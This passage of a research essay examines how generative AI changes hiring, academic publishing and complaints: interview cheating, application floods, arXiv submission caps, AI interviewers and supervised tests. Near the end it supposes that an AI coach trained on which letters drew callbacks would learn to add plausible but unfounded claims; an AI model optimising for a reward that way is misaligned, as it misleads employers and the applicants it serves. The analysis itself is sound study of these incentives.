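Both sets of figures could be accurate. The 155 employers in the 2025 ISE survey hired more than 31,000 students, or about 200 each (Isherwood, 2025, *Early careers recruitment in 2025*). Suppose an employer interviewed only 200 candidates and 3% used live help. It would meet six users on average, with about a 0.2% chance of meeting none. Employers usually interview several people for each job, though some hire far fewer than 200. So even if very few candidates used AI during interviews, most large employers would have met at least one who did. The third of employers who reported no incident in 2026 may have missed some.

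Candidates may not admit to cheating, and live tools have probably spread since 2025, so 3% is likely to be too low now. Other figures are much higher but less reliable. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous network for professionals, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in interviews, according to Rumage. Blind's users may not be typical of all workers. Fabric, an AI interview company, analyzed nearly 20,000 interviews and found signs of cheating in 38.5% of candidates and 48% of those for technical jobs, according to SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals. These signs don't prove cheating, and Fabric has a reason to set a low threshold because it sells interviews designed with AI cheating in mind.

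### Should candidates be allowed to use AI?

Recruiters mostly agree that candidates shouldn't use AI to answer questions about their own skills and experience. Matt Erhard, a recruiter quoted by Rumage, says that interviewers also want to learn about a candidate's personality and how she communicates, which they can't do if the words aren't her own. A candidate who secretly reads out AI answers also shows that she is willing to deceive the employer. There are exceptions. If the network engineer who learned English at thirty used live captions to follow the questions, his answers would still be his own.

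Coding tests are more contentious because programmers now use AI at work. Amazon and Google tell applicants not to use it and disqualify those they catch. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, also forbids it. Meta has been trying out an interview in which candidates can use an AI assistant. The founders of Interview Coder, a tool for cheating in these tests, call LeetCode-style problems useless because they don't resemble real programming. They have a financial interest in that view, but many employers who allow AI presumably partly agree.

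Supporters of a ban on AI help fear that unqualified people will pass, and that programmers who depend on AI won't be able to fix its mistakes. Supporters of AI use reply that a test without it measures how people work under conditions they will never face on the job. Each side is right about a different kind of job.

| Candidate | Score alone | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 80 |

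An employer whose staff use AI all day should hire A, and one whose staff have to work without it should hire B. Either employer can find the right person by testing both candidates under the conditions of the job. An employer who bans AI but can't enforce the ban may end up comparing one candidate's aided score with the other's unaided score. The result then depends on who cheats, regardless of which skill the employer wants. A would win 85 to 75 if only A cheated, and B would win 80 to 60 if only B cheated.

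Henry Kirk, who co-founded an engineering agency, said that more than half of 700 applicants used AI in an online coding test despite explicit instructions not to. Applicants can ignore such instructions on a take-home task too, because employers see only the finished work. Employers can still use the task to judge what applicants produce with AI tools, provided that everyone knows the tools are allowed.

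Allowing AI makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee an informative test. If the model can do the whole task, everyone gets nearly the same score and the employer learns little. The employer needs a task where the candidate's own ability still affects the score. Flaschen lets candidates use AI in a two-hour, in-person coding test, and almost all of them do. They also have to explain their thinking to her engineers and debug the code. Someone who needed a chatbot to answer the engineers' questions would almost certainly fail, because the team couldn't communicate with them. Her test measures how well candidates perform with AI tools and some of the understanding a programmer needs when those tools go wrong.

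In ISE's 2025 survey, 46% of employers had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages. Employers who permitted AI most often did so for CVs and cover letters (61%) and application questions (41%). Another 29% of all those surveyed advised candidates not to use AI but took no action if they did, which mainly disadvantages candidates who follow the advice.

Candidates are now more likely to know the rules on using AI. The share of employers giving guidance on it rose from 55% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, according to ISE. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) recommends that employers define acceptable use. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 students and graduates, reported in Prospects Luminate's *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026), 73% had used AI at some point when applying, but most thought it unfair for employers to use it at most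 stages, especially in online interviews and virtual assessments.

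## More submissions, and polish that no longer marks quality

Interviews and supervised tasks take so much time that employers can offer them to only a few applicants. Employers still choose those few from written applications, which now arrive in far greater numbers. By June 2025, people were sending 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, up 45%, according to Semafor's *Recruiters swamped with AI-generated job applications* (2025). Economists call it congestion when extra applications leave readers less time for each one.

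### Why cheap applications crowd each other out

Suppose 100 people are competing for 20 jobs, and each applies to ten of them. Each employer gets 50 applications, and an applicant has about a one in five chance of being hired. If a chatbot then makes applying take almost no effort, everyone may apply to all 20 jobs. Each employer gets 100 applications but still hires one person, so the average applicant is no better off. But the chances of someone who still sent only ten would fall to about one in ten, so she has to send more to keep the chances she had before.

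The extra applications are probably weaker, because people usually apply first to the jobs that suit them best. In a LinkedIn survey reported in HRO Today's *Most job applications fail to meet listed criteria*, 73% of human resources professionals said fewer than half of the applications they received met all the listed criteria.

A recruiter with ten hours for 200 applications has three minutes for each, or 90 seconds if the number doubles. In practice, she will probably skim them all and read only the most promising ones properly. The table assumes that a skim takes one minute and a proper reading another ten.

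| Applications | Minutes spent skimming | Minutes left | Applications read properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 40 (20%) |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 20 (5%) |
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

When applications double, the share she reads properly falls from 20% to 5%, and she rejects the rest after a skim. A skim mostly picks up surface cues such as clean prose and familiar keywords, which AI can supply to anyone. She therefore relies more on these cues just as they become less informative.

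She could work longer, but 22% of the professionals in LinkedIn's survey already spent three to five hours a day sifting applications.

### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Newer figures also show large increases. Garnaik (2026), in *Linkedin data shows job competition surge across India*, reports that applications per open role in India have more than doubled since early 2022. City AM's *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze* reports a similar rise in Britain and attributes it to a slowing economy and more competition for jobs as well as AI.

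The Indian figure is a poor measure of AI's effect. Applications per role would double if openings halved and everyone kept applying as before. The comparison also starts several months before ChatGPT's release.

LinkedIn's 45% figure is the rise in total applications, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of openings, but it combines the number of people applying with how many applications each one sends. If 15% more people applied and each sent 26% more applications, the total would rise by about 45%. Applications per person wouldn't isolate the effect of AI either, because people who keep getting rejected apply to more jobs. In LinkedIn's survey, 37% of job seekers said they were applying more than ever but hearing back less, which could happen in a weak job market even if no one used chatbots.

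LinkedIn itself has pointed to the job market. In a 2024 interview for the Associated Press' *Insider Q&A*, its chief product officer, Tomer Cohen, described a very competitive market and many more applications. The company had just released AI tools that tailor résumés and write cover letters. AI probably explains a substantial part of the growth since then, but these figures can't show how much. To measure AI's share, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they started using AI and compare them with similar people who didn't. A study of scientists comes close to doing this.

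### Scientists who use LLMs post more papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from three large archives: arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). They identified AI writing by its choice of words, as Lee and colleagues did with the engineering school's essays, and counted authors as LLM users once one of their abstracts looked AI-assisted.

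After that point, authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using an LLM. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries they were 24% to 46%. One would expect this difference if LLMs mainly save writing time. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, gives the example of a researcher who takes three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one hour.

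The estimates may be too high. The method can identify LLM users only when they post a paper, so it tends to select people in productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't establish cause. On the other hand, their data end in June 2024, and today's models can help with much more of a research project.

### Complex prose and weak papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated writing still goes with good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score:

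reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34, and one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. A lower score means more complex text. The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

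Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without an LLM, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Complex writing, with long words and dense sentences, partly reflects people's command of a technical subject when they write without an LLM, but when they use one, it may mostly reflect how much of the text the LLM wrote.

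An editor usually can't tell which group a paper belongs to, so the relationship between polish and quality across all papers matters more to her. Fourie expects that relationship to weaken towards zero, and to reverse only if authors with weaker evidence use AI more. He also expects polished prose to become more informative where poor English used to hide good research. Cowgill and colleagues' results for writers from non-English-speaking countries are consistent with this.

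The ICLR reviewers gave complex LLM-assisted papers lower scores, so the prose evidently didn't persuade them, but people who only skim are easier to mislead. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that its moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and could often tell from a quick look that an author didn't know the field. Now the abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable, and a moderator may find the missing steps only by trying to follow the argument. Polished writing can therefore take up readers' time even when it doesn't persuade them.

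### What happened at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,957 first submissions to the management journal Organization Science, whose AI task force wrote the paper. The journal received 42% more submissions in the two years ending in late 2025 than in the two years ending in late 2023. The earlier period includes a year when ChatGPT was already available, so the comparison may understate the growth since its release.

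AI-assisted papers made up the whole increase in submissions, while the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell. This doesn't prove that AI caused all of the increase, because some authors who would have submitted anyway also started writing with AI.

The researchers estimated AI use by running the abstracts through the detector Pangram. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. A desk rejection is one an editor makes without sending the paper to reviewers.

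| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

The last column slightly exaggerates the difference. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were still under review. Among reviewed papers that had received either decision, 15% in the bottom row were invited to revise, compared with 23% in the top row. Editors had already removed most of the weak papers, but reviewers still had to assess more papers for each invitation among the heavily AI-written ones.

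Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors recognised the writing as AI, so the editors were probably judging the research. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. Heavy AI use may therefore indicate a weaker author or project without making the paper worse.

Using AI also didn't narrow the gap in desk rejections between teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries and other teams. After adjustment for readability and AI use, the rate was 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely in those countries. Better English can't help much if editors are rejecting these papers for their topic, theory or methods.

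Gartenberg and colleagues also conclude that AI has made the writing worse, but this depends on the measure. They treat a low Flesch score as a sign of bad writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a sign of complexity, which used to be associated with better papers. The AI text was harder to read, but by Gartenberg and colleagues' other measures it had fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific language.

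AI makes papers easier to write, which probably increases submissions most where universities reward the number of publications. To test this, Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 business schools that had published much more in 24 prestigious journals after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005. They matched these with 48 schools that had similar earlier records but had responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the schools that had responded more strongly. The researchers had to infer from each school's past behaviour how strongly it rewarded publication counts.

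Reviewers are using AI too. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30% of the journal's reviews show some AI involvement. Heavily AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on data than human ones. Using AI can save a reviewer time, but an author whose data is the main weakness of her paper may get less useful criticism.

### Caps on submissions

arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then doubled again in two years, to 40,363, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

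The archive had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, as Gault (2026) reports. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires indisputable evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. People who submit worthless papers can easily avoid leaving such evidence if they are careful.

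On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. Before AI, writing a paper took enough work that moderators had to restrain only the occasional author who submitted far too many. Now they see more thin papers, studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, delaying good papers by days or weeks.

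The cap gives some authors a reason to be selective again. Someone with five papers ready has to hold back three, presumably the weakest, but someone with a single bad paper has no more reason than before to hold it back. The cap should therefore work well if Dietterich is right that a few people cause most of the trouble. But a year earlier, Ginsparg had told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, and many of them probably send no more than one or two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) adds that the limit applies to the person submitting, so large groups can get around it by having co-authors take turns.

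arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 4% a month over the previous year, so the author cap made no visible difference to the total. But one month is too short to judge the cap, and moderators may still have had less work if the worst offenders sent fewer papers.

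Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions lets volunteers' time determine how much science gets published. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected submissions count towards the limit. A cap treats a productive laboratory and a spammer alike, but without one, the laboratory's papers have to wait behind the spammer's. Whether to cap submissions therefore depends on how quickly arXiv can find a better way to sort them.

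Research funders face tighter constraints because their money is limited. If a funder can support 200 projects, doubling the applications from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the success rate from 20% to 10% and raises the number of teams writing unsuccessful proposals from 800 to 1,800. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The NIH also said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. The limit is much easier to enforce than the rule on originality, since the NIH can count a researcher's applications without working out who wrote them.

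### Complaints to a financial regulator

AI-written text has done better in consumer complaints. Americans can complain about a bank or lender to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, and the company has to respond. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied 1,134,512 such complaints from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that using an LLM raised the chance of relief, such as a refund or a correction, by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

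*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. By March 2024, a detector classed almost 10% of complaints as very likely AI-written. Since ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of such complaints had brought relief, compared with 39.9% of those that appeared human-written. People who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers used differences between neighbourhoods in internet access and English proficiency. These affect how likely people are to use an LLM but should have no direct effect on how a company responds. Before ChatGPT, local English proficiency had no significant relationship with relief, which supports this assumption. Internet access alone was weakly related to relief, so it is less reliable for this purpose.

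The researchers also had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Then 301 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher. In a separate test with unedited complaints, those that had won money scored 0.55 points higher than those that had won nothing. The increase from editing was therefore more than half the difference between successful and unsuccessful complaints.

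This doesn't show whether the extra relief went to people who deserved it. The bureau's data record only what companies decided, and a company can refund an unjustified complaint or refuse a justified one. AI may make a confused account of a real billing error clear enough for the company to find the error. But a company may also pay because a professional letter looks like the start of a legal dispute, whether or not the complaint is justified. To separate these explanations, researchers could edit complaints whose merits are known and check whether the justified ones gain more.

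AI may still do less harm with complaints than in hiring. A company can check many complaints against its own account records, while a recruiter has no record of an applicant's ability. Refunding one customer also doesn't prevent another from getting a refund, so companies don't need to rank complaints. And a complaint is useful mainly for the information in it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, make a similar distinction about the millions of automated comments sent to the US communications regulator in 2017. Automation matters less if the regulator wants information and arguments than if it treats each comment as a sign that a citizen cared enough to write.

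A higher volume of complaints could still reduce the benefit. If complaining becomes easy enough for people to dispute every charge, staff will have less time to check each case and more reason to send a standard refusal. A customer with a real billing error would then be less likely to have anyone look up her account, even though her letter is clearer.

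## How gatekeepers change what they trust, and who gains or loses

A recruiter who gets more letters and learns less from each has to find out about applicants some other way. She can ask people who know them, interview them, test them under supervision, or keep reading letters but give them less weight. Every option takes somebody's time or money, and coaches can prepare applicants for most of them.

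### Recommendations and contacts

Kessler, who considers the cover letter dead, wants employers to rely more on letters of recommendation. In a later Knowledge at Wharton column, he points out that these letters were never hard to write, since many recommenders use a template or ask the candidate for a first draft. The letter is informative because the recommender stakes their reputation on it. If a professor recommends a mediocre student to a firm this year, the firm will ignore the professor's recommendations in future. By this argument, it hardly matters whether AI writes the text, as long as the recommender decides whom to support.

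Kessler and Sara Heller of the University of Michigan tested such letters with young people who had held summer jobs through a New York City programme, choosing at random who would be eligible. Supervisors decided which eligible workers deserved a letter and answered a short survey about them, and the researchers turned favourable answers into letters. Access to a letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. When the researchers invited some recipients to apply for a real short-term job, only 41% attached the letter. In his earlier Knowledge at Wharton column, Kessler estimates that using a letter raises employment and earnings by 10% to 15%.

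The supervisors hadn't written any of the text, so the letters' value probably came from their judgment. It's less clear that reputation explains the result, because a summer supervisor may never deal with most of the employers who read her letter and so risks little by being too kind. Perhaps the letters worked because supervisors had no strong reason to exaggerate, or because the letters confirmed that a teenager had turned up for work. If recommendations become the main way to get an interview, supervisors will face more pressure to support everyone, and a chatbot will let them produce each letter in two minutes.

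Kessler also suggests that applicants meet current employees for coffee, since they can't spend the same hour on anything else. These meetings are good evidence of interest, but they are much easier for someone who lives nearby, has free afternoons and knows whom to ask.

### Paying to show interest

LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes two field experiments on large online job markets. In the first, workers could bid platform coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants. This raised their chance of getting the job by about 41%. Four-fifths of the gain came from the higher position. The rest, a rise of about 8%, came from a label showing employers that the applicant had paid. Employers who saw the label were also more likely to rehire the same worker later, which suggests better matches.

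In the second experiment, workers could rent an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week. They could already state their availability for free, but nearly 89% claimed to have at least 30 hours a week, so employers learned little from those claims. About 40% of active workers rented the badge, and they tended to be those already getting more invitations and contracts. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts.

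Charging a small fee per application can limit how many an applicant sends, even if a chatbot can write eighty tailored letters for them. But even a small fee is harder for some people to pay. Greenhouse has tried a version without money, giving candidates a limited number of flags to mark jobs they especially want.

New signals can also backfire. *When “Signals” Boomerang* found that employers on a freelance platform penalised workers who offered a guarantee, and that these workers performed worse on average. The penalty was smaller for workers with high reputations, so a guarantee was a poor substitute for a track record.

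### Interviews led by AI

Interviewing people in person makes live prompting much harder, but it takes up recruiters' time and applicants have to travel. Software could let employers interview far more people by phone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, out of about 70,000 received, to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the human interviewers, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

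With the AI interviewer, 9.73% of applicants got an offer, compared with 8.70% with a human interviewer, a 12% increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Retention rose by more than offers did, so the extra offers apparently didn't go to people who soon left. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the hired workers were no less productive.

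The AI may have done better because it was more consistent. It covered more topics on average, but only slightly more of its interviews met the researchers' standard for being comprehensive (42%, compared with 39% of human ones). Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and may have judged those applicants less harshly than the ones they had interviewed themselves.

The experiment doesn't show that AI interviews resist coaching, because it varied who asked the questions and didn't measure whether applicants had help with the answers. Jabarian and Henkel mention reading from a script as a way to game the system, but they didn't measure how often applicants did it or whether anyone noticed. About three-quarters of the applications were for phone interviews, where the interviewer couldn't see the applicant's screen.

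The retention figures suggest that in spring 2025 scripts weren't undermining the process any more than they were in human interviews. But an AI that asks everyone similar questions may make it easier for coaches to prepare answers. Researchers could test this by letting a random group of applicants use a chatbot during the call, then checking how well the interview scores predicted their work.

Some applicants dislike dealing with AI. In the Philippine experiment, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the AI had technical problems in another 7% of cases. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which about a quarter fewer took part when they knew AI would match them with employers. But 3.3% of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6% after a human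 one.

AI interviews might also help people with unimpressive résumés. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw a report on each applicant's AI interview chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger AI-assessed skills. This is partly circular, because the recruiters had read the AI's assessment before choosing. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited completed the interview, so the rest couldn't benefit from it.

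### Choosing the interviewer

When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose between an AI and a human, 78% chose the AI. These applicants had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human, so an employer could learn something from the choice itself.

Suppose 66 of 100 strong applicants and 90 of 100 weak ones choose the AI interviewer, so the overall share is also 78%. Of the 44 who choose a human, 34 are strong, or 77%. Of the 156 who choose the AI, 66 are strong, or 42%. The employer can therefore update its view of an applicant before the interview begins.

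Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment, of how employers might use an applicant's choice of interviewer. If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better. Employers then hire more people, including more weak ones, and end up worse off. If employers secretly take the choice into account, they hire much more accurately, but weaker applicants lose.

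Once applicants know that their choice of interviewer matters, a coach can tell the weak ones to ask for a human. In the model, the choice still stays informative, presumably because asking for a human is risky for someone who expects to do badly with one. Employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, while weak applicants remain worse off than if employers assigned interviewers at random. But employers should be careful about inferring much from one person's choice. In the experiment, the AI called applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked, and then asked them to choose. Some may have stayed with it for convenience.

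### Supervised tests and work trials

A test taken without AI shows what people can do on their own, which their practice records may not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site with no enforced restriction on AI. Some also reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so looked for signs of it in practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt.

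Among users with no link to the supervised contests, those who showed more of these signs after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. Scoring one standard deviation higher on these signs was associated with a smaller improvement, by about 6% of the average gain. Among people who had joined in the AI era and reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better team scores, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao suggests that some people use AI to practise and others use it to avoid practising, and that supervised contests separate the two groups. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Another limitation is that Yao measured improvement using ratings from Codeforces contests, where people could have used AI.

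Coaches can prepare applicants for a supervised test but can't help them during it. Tests also cost money to run, and someone who can't take a day off may have to miss one.

A work trial, in which a candidate does the job for a few days, is more direct but even harder to fit around an existing job. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that trials made up of routine tasks no longer distinguish between candidates once AI can do those tasks for anyone. Employers can make trials informative again by adding creative work on which more capable people still have an advantage, but they would have to keep checking that new models hadn't removed that advantage. The paper also points out that AI can help people learn faster, so trials become permanently uninformative only if AI improves faster than it helps people improve.

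### The return of admissions tests

US colleges already have supervised tests in the SAT and ACT, but many stopped requiring them when test centres closed during the pandemic. EdSurge's *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions* reports that all eight Ivy League universities have restored the requirement or plan to, with Columbia the last, for the 2027–28 admissions cycle. The University of California stopped considering scores altogether. By August 2026, more than 3,000 of its professors had signed a letter asking it to require the mathematics section again for science and engineering applicants, The EDU Ledger reports. However, only 161 of 2,247 colleges require scores for 2026–27, according to a count by FairTest, which tracks testing policies, cited in The Washington Times (2026).

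AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the change. Dartmouth, Yale and MIT say test scores help them find talented students at underfunded schools. Friedman, who helped lead a study of 12 elite colleges, told Higher Ed Dive that scores there predict academic preparation far better than school grades, because too many applicants have nearly perfect grades. But *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* reports contrary findings for a large urban public system, so the case for tests may be weaker outside elite colleges.

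Even a test that predicts grades well may change few admissions decisions. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 13,000 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. GRE scores substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. But if the programme already used detailed transcripts and other application materials, adding the scores would raise admitted students' average grades by only 0.03 points.

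The effect is small because most applicants get the same decision with or without test scores, and those whose decisions change are often about equally good. If test scores change who gets one in five of the places, and each new student earns grades 0.15 points higher than the person she replaces, the class average rises by 0.03 points. But much of the study's data probably predates ChatGPT. If AI has made the rest of the application less informative, a supervised test should now add more.

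Requiring scores may also discourage some people from applying. FutureEd's *The Impact of Test-Optional Policies on College Admissions and Enrollment* describes one private university where making scores optional coincided with a larger and more diverse pool of applicants. However, the change made no difference to which students enrolled. The comparison also covers only two years, one of them during the pandemic.

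### Giving letters less weight

Employers can also keep using letters but rely on them less. In Frankel and Kartik's example, an employer who commits to a weight of 0.59 makes smaller errors than one who keeps adjusting the weight and ends up at 0.68. The table shows why by separating the information lost to gaming from the error that comes from giving the letters too much or too little weight for the information they still contain.

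| Weight on letters | Error from gaming | Error from the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.68, the employer is making the best use of the letters he receives, so he loses very little by reducing the weight slightly. But applicants respond by gaming less, which makes the letters more informative. At a weight of 0.59, he loses 0.03 by underusing the letters and gains 0.06 from reduced gaming.

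Breaking the commitment would help him only once. After the letters arrive, a weight of 0.74 would cut his error to 0.26. But if applicants then expect 0.74, his error will be about 0.36 next time, even if he makes the best use of their letters.

A college that underuses test scores loses good students to its rivals and does little to reduce gaming, because applicants still prepare for the tests that other colleges use. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition between colleges may therefore make admissions less accurate. Government rules or an agreement between colleges could help. A dominant gatekeeper such as Google has a better chance of changing people's behaviour on its own. An ordinary employer also has to convince applicants, who can't see how it makes decisions, that letters count for less.

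The advice reverses if gaming ability makes up enough of what the employer wants to measure, which in the same example means more than about 38%. He should then give letters more weight than he would settle on by adjusting. This might apply to a marketing agency, but probably not to a hospital hiring nurses.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) consider any hiring rule an employer could commit to, and count applicants' effort as a loss. Employers in their model can see credentials and work history but have to infer other qualities from material that applicants can manipulate. The more applicants differ in their ability to manipulate this material, the closer the best rule comes to hiring on credentials and work history alone.

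Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly and giving some of the others an optional, demanding task. Suppose even the best manipulators would inflate their score by at most 30 points to get the job. A required score of 100 then excludes everyone whose true score is below 70. Few people pass, but they can be better than the applicants they replace. The argument assumes that, among people with similar records, manipulation ability is unrelated to the qualities the employer wants. It also depends on differences in that ability growing, but free chatbots may shrink them.

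### Newcomers and people without contacts

Hiring on credentials and work history is worst for people who have little of either. Employers on Freelancer.com could turn to reputation when letters became less useful, but Cui and colleagues warn that first-time jobseekers and college applicants may have fewer alternatives to offer. Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which AI makes application materials less informative, so a firm relies more on experience and rejects newcomers who would have done well. A fairly cheap assessment before the full evaluation gives these newcomers another chance.

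This case rests more on theory than on measured losses. Recent US graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But AI can now do much of the routine research and writing that employers used to give junior staff, which could reduce hiring even if cover letters were as informative as before.

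The New York experiment offers some hope for newcomers, because one summer job was enough to earn a useful recommendation. But many young people don't ask for one, so programmes like this could help by offering letters automatically.

### People who had a handicap before AI

The evidence of gains is more direct for people who write in a second language. ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate in judging writers from non-English-speaking countries on one of the two measures Cowgill and colleagues used. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, where most people lived in such countries, grammar software increased hiring without making employers noticeably less satisfied.

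People who could never afford a consultant can now get similar help for free, but the evidence that they benefit is weaker. At the engineering school that Lee and colleagues studied, poorer applicants seemed to use AI slightly more than others, and applicants who used it more were less likely to be admitted.

These gains also depend on gatekeepers still reading what applicants write. The network engineer who learned English at thirty can now send a letter that does justice to his work. If employers stop reading letters and interview everyone by phone, his stiff English will count against him again. An AI interviewer might not solve this, because recruiters in the Philippine experiment gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews than after their own. That makes sense for customer service in English, but not for network engineering. A supervised technical task would be fairer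 to him, and to a newcomer without references, if both could get time off to take it.

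## Building coaches that improve the person as well as the application

A supervised task gives applicants a reason to learn the work as well as a chance to show they can do it. Whether an AI coach helps them learn depends on what its developers reward. A developer who judges a coach by how many of its users get accepted will favour the easiest way to raise that number. If the developer trains an LLM on which past letters drew callbacks, training will strengthen any habit associated with callbacks, including asking about a real project and adding a plausible claim about forecasting, even if the developer never intended the second.

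Coaches that grade practice answers can have a similar problem. *Feasibility and Acceptability of A Self-Directed Virtual Interview Preparation Tool* describes software that Indiana University's medical school offered its class of 2023. Students filmed answers to practice questions, and the software gave each recording a grade out of 100 and a gold, silver or bronze token. The token was based on AI feedback about pace, eye contact with the webcam and use of "power words", words meant to stir emotion or inspire action. The tool also had lessons on answering common questions, but looking at the camera would probably have helped a student earn gold more than thinking of a better example.

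### When a score makes people improve

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model when a scoring rule leads people to improve and when it leads them to game the rule. A person divides a fixed number of hours among several activities, each of which raises one or more features, such as an interview rating, at its own rate. The evaluator sees only the features, not the activities, and can score them by any rule that never penalises better features. The person chooses the activities that give her the highest score, and a coach paid by results would choose the same ones for her.

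Suppose the would-be analyst has ten hours to prepare for an interview, and the employer looks only at the interview rating. An hour spent working through messy data and explaining her reasoning aloud adds 2 points to the rating. An hour spent memorising answers from a chatbot adds 3, so the coach has her spend all ten hours memorising. Giving the interview more weight wouldn't change this. But if the employer asks follow-up questions that a memorised answer doesn't cover, an hour of memorising may add only 1 point, and the coach would then have her practise working through data instead.

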